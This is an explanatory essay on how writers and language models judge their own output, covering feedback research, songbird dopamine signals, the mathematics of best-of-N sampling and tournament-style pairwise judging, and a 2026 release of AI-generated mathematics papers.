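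Writers may find it especially hard to judge whether their own work is clear, because they already know what they meant. *Lifting the curse of knowing* describes an experiment in which people judged whether someone else would hear a remark as sarcastic. Participants who privately knew that the speaker was being sarcastic tended to think the listener would notice too. This bias disappeared after they saw how listeners actually took such remarks, but not after they learned only whether their own judgments were right. The experiment didn't involve drafts, but it suggests that a writer would learn more from hearing a reader explain her argument back to her than from being told that it was unclear.

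### Where the standard comes from

People need a standard to judge their own work against, as a violinist compares her playing with the sound she imagines. When a task has clear rules, a teacher can supply that standard quickly. Kruger and Dunning's ten-minute lesson gave students a method for testing each answer, which they could immediately apply to answers they had already given.

Examples were less useful without that kind of guidance. The worst students in the grammar experiment graded five classmates' tests, then looked at their own again and rated themselves about as highly as before. Some of those five tests were much better than theirs, but nobody had told them which ones. The best students learned from the same tests and raised their estimates of their own rank. They had known roughly how many questions they got right, but had wrongly assumed everyone else did equally well.

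Standards for writing take longer to learn, because no short list of rules covers what makes an essay good. Teachers often try to convey these standards in comments on drafts. Sommers studied such comments in 1982 and found that many were vague, could have applied to any text, and mixed small corrections with large ones, so students couldn't tell what mattered most. In an experiment published the same year, George Hillocks had students practice revising toward particular goals over several pieces of writing, with comments focused on those goals. Their new pieces also improved, which suggests that the students had learned some of the standards and could apply them without the teacher.

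### A bird that grades its own song

*Correctness is its own reward* describes how a young male zebra finch memorizes the courtship song of a single adult male and later practices alone until he can reproduce it. He isn't given food for singing well. To improve, he has to compare his singing with the song he remembers, and his brain has to treat a close match as a reward.

In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues measured this evaluation directly. They recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that in many animals signals whether a reward was larger or smaller than expected. While a finch sang, the researchers sometimes played a sound over one syllable, so that the bird heard himself get it wrong. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable came out undistorted, at the moment when the distortion might have come. The bird heard only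 his ordinary song then, so the neurons were not simply reacting to an unpleasant noise.

The signal behaves like a prediction error,

*δ* = *q* − *q̂*,

where *q* is how good the syllable sounded and *q̂* is how good the bird expected it to sound. Count an undistorted syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0. If the researchers distort half of them, the bird should come to expect 0.5, which makes the error +0.5 for a clean syllable and −0.5 for a distorted one. If they distort only a fifth, he should expect 0.8, so a clean syllable gives +0.2 and a distorted one −0.8. Gadagkar and his colleagues did find that the size of the response depended on how often the distortion occurred.

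The signal indicates which of the finch's attempts was better. It doesn't indicate whether he sings well compared with other finches, but he can improve without knowing that.

Recordings alone can't prove that the bird learns from the signal, but experiments that interfere with dopamine give some further evidence. In *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, researchers reduced dopamine in Bengalese finches and altered what the birds heard of their own singing. Finches normally adjust their song to correct the errors they hear, and the loss of dopamine disrupted this adjustment. The loss may also have affected how much effort the birds made, so dopamine may do more than signal errors.

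The finch experiment shows that a brain can evaluate its own performance without outside reward. Something similar may happen in people. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes structural similarities between the birds' song circuits and the human brain regions that control the voice. People also produce a characteristic electrical signal, measurable at the scalp, when they make a mistake. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* reviews a theory that a drop in dopamine causes this signal and helps the person learn from the mistake.

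But neither result shows that Ruth can judge essays reliably. The finch compares his sound with one song he memorized, whereas Ruth has no memorized paragraph to match, and the best opening for her essay may not resemble anything she has read. The dopamine recordings also don't show whether the standard is good, since a finch who learned from a poor singer could have a perfectly accurate error signal and still end up with a poor song.

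### Wrong standards and missing signals

Practice against a wrong standard can make a person both worse and more confident. In a 1981 case study, the writing teacher Thomas Newkirk described a college student who left out important details because he was afraid of boring his readers. Such a student may revise carefully and still make the essay emptier with each draft, because his *p* in the formula above is below one half.

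The students who didn't get Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson had a similar problem. Those in the bottom quarter solved almost none of the ten puzzles, which suggests they were consistently applying a wrong rule, since careless guessing should get a few right. At first they thought they had solved 5.8 on average. Checking their answers against the same wrong rule only reassured them, and they raised their estimate to 6.3.

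Outside feedback could correct a wrong standard, but Kruger and Dunning give several reasons why it often doesn't. People rarely tell each other that their work is bad. After some decisions, people never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Failure is also hard to interpret, because success usually requires several things to go right, and a problem with any one of them can cause failure. If the council rejects Sunday opening, Ruth's essay may have been weak, or the town may have had no money.

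Sometimes a signal exists but is too weak to use. Suppose a good letter to the council succeeds 10 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent. Although good letters are twice as effective, Ruth would have to send more than 400 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

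## What drawing many outputs from an unchanged model buys

Ruth can't always tell which of her openings is better, and a model can't always identify its best candidate either. To calculate how much a model could gain from producing many candidates, we first assume a perfect judge that always picks the best one and uses no time or compute. Real judges make mistakes, and comparing hundreds of candidates takes a lot of time or compute, so these gains are upper limits.

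### Tasks with a right answer

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a particular math problem each time it tries. The chance that all *N* candidates are wrong is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Coverage is the chance that at least one is right, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Candidates | Coverage when *p* = 0.1 | Coverage when *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 97% | 3% |
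| 500 | almost 100% | 39% |
| 2,302 | almost 100% | 90% |

When *p* is 0.1, the model needs only 22 candidates for 90 percent coverage. When *p* is 0.001, it needs 2,302.

An unchanged model's 500th output is no more likely to be right than its first, but each extra output cuts the chance that all of them are wrong by the same proportion. The chance of at least one right output therefore follows an exponential curve. Individual people's learning curves often have this shape too, so a graph of the model's success against its number of tries can look like a graph of someone learning.

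Researchers usually measure coverage over a whole set of problems. If *p* varies between problems, putting its average into the formula overstates coverage. Suppose *p* is 0.1 for half the problems and 0.001 for the other half. The average is about 0.05, which would give 81 percent coverage with 32 candidates. The true figure is 50 percent, because most extra candidates go to easy problems the model has already solved or to hard ones it rarely solves even in 32 tries.

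In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an influential study of repeated sampling, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model write up to 250 candidate fixes for each of 300 real software problems. They counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed the project's tests. The model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one candidate each and 56 percent with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43 percent with single attempts. If each candidate had had a 15.9 percent chance of success on every problem, 27 candidates would have been enough to solve 99 percent of them. The model's chance must therefore have been far below its average on many problems.

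Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the shape of such curves in 2025. The chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially as *N* grows, but the average across a benchmark often follows a power law, because problems with very small *p* make up a growing share of the remaining failures. For example, if *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be 1/(*N* + 1), and each halving would take about twice as many candidates. Averaging has the same effect on learning curves.

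### Tasks with degrees of quality

No opening for the library essay is simply right, so coverage doesn't apply to it. Suppose instead that a fair reader's scores for the model's openings follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected score of the best of *N* candidates, in standard deviations above the average, is

*E*(*N*) = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

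where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of draws that fall below *x*. The formula adds up the ways in which one candidate can land at *x* while the other *N* − 1 land below it.

| Candidates | Standard deviations above average | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 60 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 71 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 80 |

The first three extra candidates add 10 points. The next 10 points take 28 more, and the 10 after that take another 468. Going from two standard deviations above average to three therefore takes roughly sixteen times as many candidates, and going from three to four takes about forty times as many again, or about 18,000 in total. The number rises this fast because about 1 draw in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, but only 1 in 741 is more than three above.

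### How often the best candidate wins

A reader who compares the best of *N* candidates with one fresh output from the same model will prefer the best of *N* with probability *N*/(*N* + 1). All *N* + 1 outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh output is best with probability 1/(*N* + 1), or 20 percent when *N* is 4. This holds for any distribution, as long as there are no ties.

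Whitaker (2024) applies the result to two identical image generators, one of which shows its first image while the other shows the best of four. People should prefer the second system 80 percent of the time, whereas developers at the time advertised improvements of a few percent. All of the benefit comes from choosing the best image, because if the second system returned one of its four at random, its win rate would be 50 percent and it would still take four times as long.

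An 80 percent win rate can come from a small improvement. If the four paragraphs are nearly equal in quality, the best of them still wins 80 percent of the time, but by a margin that hardly matters. The rate also depends on the other side making only one attempt. The best of *N* beats the best of *M* with probability *N*/(*N* + *M*), so the model needs 16 candidates to win 80 percent of the time against a rival that picks the best of four.

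Whitaker also tried best-of-N on text, with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. An automatic benchmark compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. Llama's win rate was 20.5 percent with single answers and 29.0 percent when a second model picked the best of ten. A perfect judge would have raised the win rate to about 60 percent, if the quality of both models' answers followed normal distributions of the same width on every prompt. The shortfall could come from errors by the judge, from prompts on which Llama was far behind, or from ten answers that were very similar, and the test can't show which.

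### Moving the average

Suppose Ruth's openings also start with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and she practices until her average is 70. The model can match that average by drawing 32 candidates and keeping the best, but it has to draw 32 again for every new task, while Ruth still needs only one attempt. That is 31 extra paragraphs per task, so if Ruth wrote 300 paragraphs in practice, the model will have generated more than that in extra paragraphs by its tenth task.

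Comparing Ruth and the model by how many paragraphs they write exaggerates her advantage, because a paragraph takes the model seconds and might take her an hour. Drawing 32 candidates each time could take less total time than training a person, even over all the library essays anyone will ever need. But Ruth needs to train only once, apart from some practice to keep up her skill, while the model has to draw the extra candidates for every task.

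Ruth can also select among her own attempts, starting from her new average. If she writes four openings and always recognizes the best, its expected score is about 80, and the model would need about 500 candidates to match it. Likewise, a learner who raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.1 needs 22 attempts for 90 percent coverage instead of 2,302. Developers can also raise a model's average by training it further, but then its capability is no longer fixed.

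### When more candidates help less

The calculations for graded quality depend on how much the candidates for a single task differ. Scores collected over many tasks can give a misleading picture of this, because some of their spread comes from differences between the tasks. If *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two candidates for the same task, measured across tasks, then the gain from best-of-N is

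√(1 − *ρ*) · *E*(*N*)

in units of the overall standard deviation. When *ρ* is 0.75, every gain is half as large, so the best of 500 is only 1.5 standard deviations above average instead of 3. The best of four still beats a fresh draw 80 percent of the time, which is another reason not to rely on win rates.

If a model opens every essay about libraries with a remark about the centuries, a judge has little to choose between. Sampling at a higher temperature would give the judge more choice, but it might also lower the essays' average quality.

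The normal distribution also assumes that exceptionally good outputs exist, even if they are rare. If the same average and standard deviation came from scores spread evenly over a fixed range, no opening could score above 67. The best of four would still score about 60, but the best of 32 would score 66, and another 468 candidates would add only one point. Nobody can reliably distinguish the two distributions using a few dozen samples, because they differ most at extreme scores, which few samples reach. An estimate of the best score among 500 candidates is therefore unreliable unless someone has drawn several hundred.

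Drawing more candidates doesn't help if *p* is effectively zero. Suppose the essay needs the year the library stopped opening on Sundays, and the model has never seen it. The model can guess many years, and a perfect judge would pick out the right one, but only because the judge already knew it. The problem is more serious for a long proof that depends on an idea the model never produces, because guessing won't produce the proof even if the judge could recognize it.

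Failures alone can't prove that *p* is zero. After 1,000 wrong candidates, *p* could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If it were that high, the next 1,000 would probably include a success.

### About 4,000 open problems

The strongest evidence that a model can do difficult work without generating many candidate outputs is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026. An unreleased model produced them, and they solved or made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

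According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Some were among the best-known open problems in their fields. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, the wife of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had worked toward a proof for many years. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

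A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing power to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's remark that using single agents would be a striking difference from that approach. But the difference may come from the problems themselves. Nothing published shows whether one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes, or how many more of the 4,000 problems a swarm would have solved.

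A model can also do a lot of computation in response to a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or as much text as 8 to 160 books of 300 pages. With that much text, a model can try an approach, find the mistake and start again. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model had generated its proofs in one shot or by an iterative process. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't answer that for most of the others.

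The release shows that a model can solve major open problems in one shot, in the sense that no person judged its drafts and asked for better ones, and apparently no one chose among many finished proofs of the same theorem. But this doesn't mean the model could have written the proofs straight through.

### What a 9 percent success rate means

The model produced a reportable result on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent. This is an average over very different problems, so we can't treat it as *p* = 0.09 for each one and expect 90 percent coverage from 24 attempts per problem. A second run on the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems would solve more than 300 if *p* were 0.09 for all of them, but none if the model always solves the same 372 and never solves the rest. The actual number is probably somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from one attempt per problem.

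The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues contrast it with the 45 percent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A longer list of problems may include more that are too hard, so the rate could fall even if the model didn't get worse.

The 722 manuscripts were also not entirely independent of one another. A proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. This dependence lets one success lead to another, but it also spreads errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

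### Choosing which problems to report

Best-of-N selects among candidates for the same task, whereas OpenAI selected which tasks to report by publishing the problems that the model solved or advanced. A reader who saw only the 372 results might think the model solves nearly every problem it is given, but it failed on about ten problems for each one it solved or advanced.

Selection of this kind also hides part of the cost. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for a solution to a major open problem.

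When OpenAI announced solutions to ten other problems in the summer of 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. For the October release, OpenAI had published the number of problems it attempted, so Marcus was wrong when he made a similar complaint that nothing was known about the failure rate.

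Leaving out the failures doesn't make the published proofs any less correct. If a model answered 4,000 true-or-false questions by tossing a coin and its developer published the 2,000 right answers, the list would not be evidence of ability. But a model would almost never produce a valid proof of a difficult theorem by luck, so even one would show that it can sometimes do such work, no matter how many attempts failed.

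This argument depends on a reliable way to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, particularly when most attempts fail. If a judge wrongly accepted only 1 percent of 3,600 failed attempts, it would add 36 false results, about a tenth of the list. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, gives mathematics an unusually good judge. About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the three that OpenAI withdrew had none.

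Even so, someone has to check that the code states the same theorem as the paper. Xena gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that omitted the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Xena sees no reason to expect errors in the remaining statements.

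## Picking the best candidate by pairwise comparison, and what it costs

A judge can pick the best of many candidates by scoring each one on its own (pointwise scoring) or by deciding which is better, two at a time (pairwise comparison). Comparing is often easier than scoring, but 500 candidates form 124,750 pairs, so the amount of work depends heavily on which pairs the judge compares.

### Comparing instead of scoring

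Suppose Ruth's teacher has to give each of 30 openings a mark out of 100. Her marks need to reflect small differences in quality, and the mark she gives the thirtieth opening has to be consistent with the one she gave the first an hour earlier. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that it is hard to do both. He was considering how a person could rate an AI system's actions, and he often had no absolute sense of how good an action was because that depended on what else the system could have done. A judge who compares two actions can see an alternative to each.

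The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He treated each impression of a specimen as a draw from a bell curve. If two specimens have average values *S*₁ and *S*₂ for a judge, then

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* · √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂).

Here *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the judge's impressions, *r* is the correlation between them, and *x* is the point on a standard bell curve below which the observed share of preferences lies. If two openings are worth 60 and 50, and the judge's impressions of each have a standard deviation of 10 points, she prefers the better opening 76 percent of the time when the impressions are independent and 84 percent of the time when their correlation is 0.5.

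Thurstone gave a reason to expect a positive correlation. A judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, and her generosity cancels out when she compares them. It wouldn't cancel out if she scored them on different days. But he also described an opposite effect: an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. For handwriting and children's drawings, he thought it safe to assume the correlation was zero.

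Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested pairwise comparison against scoring on seven tasks in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. For each task, they hired 100 online workers and randomly assigned each one to compare items or to score them. They turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
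|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

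The last two tasks have no right answers, so their percentages show how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and produced fewer errors or disagreements in six. The exception was taglines, which is probably the task most like judging the opening of an essay. The 44 percent disagreement on taglines is close to the 50 percent expected if workers chose at random. If workers chose independently and all had the same chance of choosing the generally preferred tagline, that chance would be about 67 percent.

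Shah and colleagues proved that as the number of judgments grows, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and scores, apart from a constant factor, even though a comparison has only two possible results and so seems to give less information. The better method is therefore the one with sufficiently less noise per judgment, however many items there are. When they combined the answers of five workers at a time, comparisons ordered the items more accurately than scores did in all three tasks they checked.

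### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that turns comparisons into a scale of quality. If candidates *i* and *j* have qualities *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ, the probability that the judge prefers *i* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)/*σ*)),

where a larger *σ* means a noisier judge. With *σ* at 10 points, an opening worth 60 beats one worth 50 about 73 percent of the time. It would beat one worth 30 about 95 percent of the time, and one worth 59 only 52 percent of the time.

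The model also works in reverse, estimating the gap between two candidates from how often a judge prefers one to the other. If a judge prefers one opening to another 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated gap is 11 points. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. This lets a program estimate how two candidates would compare even if the judge never saw them together.

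According to the model, a judge makes most of her mistakes when the candidates are close, which is also when a mistake loses the least. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 30 openings is on average about 4 points better than the second best. With a gap that size, the judge picks the better one only 60 percent of the time, but picking the other loses only those 4 points. On a math problem, choosing a nearly right answer over the right one can lose all the credit.

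### When preferences run in circles

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every candidate has a place on a single scale. Suppose a judge prefers the locked door to the boy in the bus shelter 80 percent of the time, and the boy to an opening with a statistic 60 percent of the time. The model predicts that she will prefer the locked door to the statistic 86 percent of the time. But she might instead prefer the statistic to the locked door 70 percent of the time, perhaps because she notices different qualities in different pairs. Each opening would then lose to another more often than not, so none would be best.

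Christiano proposed treating such preferences as a game. Two players each choose an opening without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose opening the judge prefers wins a point from the other. A player who always chose the locked door would lose on average to one who always chose the statistic. In the game's minimax equilibrium, each player chooses at random with probabilities that prevent the other from gaining an advantage, which here are 1/6 for the locked door, 1/3 for the boy and 1/2 for the statistic. To get a single opening, one would draw it with the same probabilities.

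Christiano thought this was the only solution that could be sensible, though he granted that it might not be. His main argument was that no replacement reliably outperforms an opening chosen this way. For example, the opening with the statistic usually beats the one with the locked door, but the locked door does better than the statistic against the opening with the boy. This guarantee is weaker than being the best, but it may be the strongest one possible when preferences are circular.

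A knockout tournament doesn't reveal the cycle in the judge's preferences. If she always followed her majority preferences, and two of the three openings met first and the winner then faced the third, the third would win every time. If she compared all three pairs, she would at least see that each opening had one win.

### Tournament formats

In a knockout tournament, candidates meet in pairs and each loser drops out, so picking a winner from *N* candidates takes *N* − 1 comparisons. A round robin compares every candidate with every other, which takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons. In a league, each candidate meets *K* randomly chosen opponents, which takes *N*·*K* comparisons, and the candidate with the highest win rate wins.

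| Format | Comparisons for 30 candidates | Comparisons for 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one comparison per match | 29 | 499 |
| League, five opponents each | 150 | 2,500 |
| Round robin | 435 | 124,750 |

A knockout produces a winner but no reliable order among the rest. After a round robin, a program can rank the candidates by counting wins or fitting the Bradley–Terry model. *Joint Consistency* (2026) also lists Elo ratings, which change after each result, as in chess. For tasks with definite answers, it describes a knockout that compares only candidates with different answers, since choosing between two candidates with the same answer can't change the result.

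Swiss tournaments pair candidates that have done about equally well so far, so more of the comparisons are between close candidates, whose order is the most uncertain. Running *R* rounds with *N* candidates takes about *N*·*R*/2 comparisons, so three rounds for 500 candidates would take 750. *HumorRank* (2026) uses this method to rank language models by how funny they are, while avoiding repeat pairings.

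Pairwise comparison takes more reading than the number of comparisons suggests, because each comparison involves two full candidates. If the 500 candidates are essays of 1,000 words, scoring each one once requires reading half a million words. A knockout requires about a million, and a round robin about 250 million. Repeating every comparison ten times to reduce noise multiplies the knockout and round-robin totals by ten.

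A knockout also takes time because each round has to wait for the one before. *N* candidates need log₂ *N* rounds, rounded up, so 30 candidates need 5 rounds and 500 need 9. With enough computers, all the matches in a round can run at once, including any repeats. If generating a candidate takes 20 seconds and a comparison takes 10, a knockout of 500 takes 110 seconds. A round robin would take 30 seconds, because none of its comparisons depends on another, but it would need 250 times as many comparisons.

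### A guarantee for knockouts

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows how many candidates and repeated comparisons are enough to make a knockout tournament reliable. In their procedure, a model generates *N* candidates, a program pairs them at random, and a model compares each pair *K* times. The candidate with more votes advances, and the program breaks ties at random.

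They assumed that each candidate is correct with probability at least *p*_gen, which is above zero. They also assumed that a single comparison between a correct and an incorrect candidate picks the correct one with probability at least *p*_comp, which is above one half. Then the probability that the tournament ends with an incorrect answer is at most

(1 − *p*_gen)^*N* + ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ · exp(−2*K*(*p*_comp − 0.5)²).

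The brackets around log₂ *N* mean rounding up. The first term is the chance that none of the *N* candidates is correct. The second covers the case where at least one is correct but the tournament picks an incorrect one. When a correct candidate meets an incorrect one, a majority of *K* votes picks the wrong one with probability at most exp(−2*K*(*p*_comp − 0.5)²). When two correct candidates meet, either can win. A correct candidate has to get through at most ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ matches, and mistakes elsewhere in the tournament don't matter, so adding up the chances of error in those matches gives the second term.

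To keep the failure probability below a target *δ*, it is enough to have

*N* ≥ (1/*p*_gen) · ln(2/*δ*) and *K* ≥ ln(2⌈log₂ *N*⌉/*δ*) / (2(*p*_comp − 0.5)²).

Suppose a candidate is correct 10 percent of the time, a comparison is right 70 percent of the time, and the target is a 10 percent chance of failure. Then *N* must be at least 10 · ln 20, which rounds up to 30. With 30 candidates there are 5 rounds, so *K* must be at least 12.5 · ln 100, which rounds up to 58. The tournament therefore takes 30 generations and 29 · 58 = 1,682 comparisons.

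The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The same formula gives 435 comparisons for a judge who is right 90 percent of the time and 6,699 for one who is right 60 percent of the time.

These numbers are sufficient but usually much larger than necessary. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, 31 comparisons per match would keep the second term below 5 percent, according to the exact formula for a majority vote. That makes 899 comparisons in total. Even that is too cautious, because it relies on a single correct candidate surviving, while 30 candidates include three correct ones on average.

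### More candidates or more repeats

Without repeating comparisons, a knockout can still become reliable if it starts with enough candidates. Chen and colleagues proved this with a recurrence. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a candidate remaining after *i* rounds is correct, and *q* the probability that a match between a correct and an incorrect candidate goes the right way. The winner of the next match is correct if both candidates were, or if just one was and it won. So

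*p*ᵢ₊₁ = *p*ᵢ² + 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*q*

when *q* is the same for every such pair, and at least that much when *q* is a minimum. As long as *q* is above one half, the probability rises every round. Starting from 10 percent, with one comparison per match and a judge who is right 70 percent of the time, it goes to 13.6, 18.3 and 24.3 percent after three rounds.

| Candidates | Comparisons per match | Total comparisons | Chance of a correct winner |
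|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 31 | 40% |
| 32 | 5 | 155 | 70% |
| 32 | 15 | 465 | 91% |
| 2,048 | 1 | 2,047 | 90% |

So under the same assumptions, 465 comparisons can achieve the same result as the 1,682 that the earlier guarantee required. In this example, repeating comparisons also takes much less compute than generating more candidates.

With *K* fixed, the chance of failure eventually falls by a constant proportion each time the number of candidates, *N*, doubles, so it follows a power law in *N*. In the example, each doubling removes about 40 percent of the remaining failures. The simple formula that Chen and colleagues derived from the recurrence is again very conservative, giving 131,072 candidates to reach 90 percent, 64 times as many as in the table.

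### Win rates against many opponents

A knockout can drop the only correct candidate after one bad match. In a league, a candidate can lose a match and still win overall, so Chen and colleagues analyzed that format as well. Their league theorem doesn't require the judge to be right about every pair. It requires that some correct candidates have an average win rate higher than that of any incorrect candidate by at least *Δ*. If the model generates such a candidate with probability *p*_cs, the chance of failure is at most

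(1 − *p*_cs)^*N* + 2*N* · exp(−*KΔ*²/8) + 2*N* · exp(−(*N* − 1)*Δ*²/8).

The second and third terms cover errors in estimating the win rates, since each candidate is compared with only some opponents and those opponents are a sample. This bound is even less practical. It requires about 2,400 candidates with about as many opponents each, or 5.6 million comparisons, when *Δ* is 0.2, the failure target is 10 percent and the split between the three terms is the one Chen and colleagues used.

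Neither a knockout nor a league is always better. Suppose the model produces answer A 20 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 60 percent, and only A is correct. If A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, a knockout with enough candidates will choose A. But if B beats C 90 percent of the time, B's average win rate is 72 percent, mostly from wins over C, while A's is 58 percent, so a league will choose B. If instead A beats B only 40 percent of the time but beats C 90 percent of the time, and B and C are even, A wins the league with an average of 72 percent. The knockout theorem gives no guarantee in this second case, because the judge is usually wrong about A and B.

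### Results on exam questions

Chen and colleagues tested both formats mainly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with models from 2024 and early 2025. The same models generated and compared the candidates, without access to the right answers.

A knockout raised the accuracy of a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from 45 percent with one candidate to 55 percent with 64. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, went from 60 percent to 72 percent with 16 candidates on a harder subset. A league with 16 candidates raised the mixture's accuracy from 45 to 53 percent. Given the same candidates, the formats differed only slightly, and neither was consistently better.

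Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, takes fewer model calls for the same number of candidates because it needs no comparisons, but the knockout was more accurate for every model except Llama 3.1. With the mixture, a knockout among 8 candidates, which took at most 40 calls, also beat a majority vote among 64 candidates, which took 64 calls. Majority voting also can't choose among library essays, because no two are the same.

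The theorems guarantee near-perfect accuracy only on problems that satisfy their assumptions, and many GPQA questions apparently don't. To check this, Chen and colleagues selected the questions on which the model sometimes generated a right answer and usually preferred right answers to wrong ones. In new trials on those questions, the knockout raised accuracy from 55 to 80 percent. Accuracy still leveled off below 100 percent, probably because the researchers could only estimate which questions met the assumptions.

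The gains also differed between subjects. On engineering questions, accuracy kept rising with more candidates for Llama, Qwen and the mixture. On philosophy questions, Llama improved more than the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing two solutions can help a model find a flaw in a calculation, but doesn't help much if the model lacks a fact. Asking the model to reason before choosing a winner also helped, although each comparison then takes more computation.

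The experiments used far fewer comparisons than the theorems call for. In the league with 16 candidates, four or five opponents each gave about the same accuracy as all fifteen. In the knockout, two or four comparisons per match were enough, and more hardly helped. The researchers used a low temperature for comparisons, so the model usually gave the same verdict when it saw the same pair in the same order. Repeating a comparison therefore added little information, and the small gain from doing so doesn't show that the model was nearly always right.

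### The same tournament with a human judge

Suppose Ruth's teacher runs the tournament of 30 openings by hand and takes three minutes to read and compare each pair. The guaranteed version requires 1,682 comparisons, so the teacher would need 84 hours, or more than two working weeks, to choose one paragraph. If Ruth spent that time practicing, she would complete most of the 100 hours that Anderson gives as the minimum for reasonable proficiency.

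A knockout with one comparison per match would take the teacher just under an hour and a half. With 500 openings, a knockout would take her 25 hours and a round robin would take 6,238 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

A person also can't easily repeat a comparison independently. If the teacher compares the locked door and the bus shelter again after ten minutes, she'll remember which one she chose. To get 58 independent opinions on each pair, she would need 57 colleagues. With 870 judges, one for every comparison in the first round, the tournament could finish in 15 minutes.

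If each opening has 100 words, the guaranteed version requires a model to read about 336,000 words, roughly three or four 300-page books. That is a lot of reading for one paragraph but quite feasible for a model, which is a large part of why people use models to judge long tournaments. A person who wants a better paragraph usually writes a few versions and revises one.

### Spending comparisons where they matter

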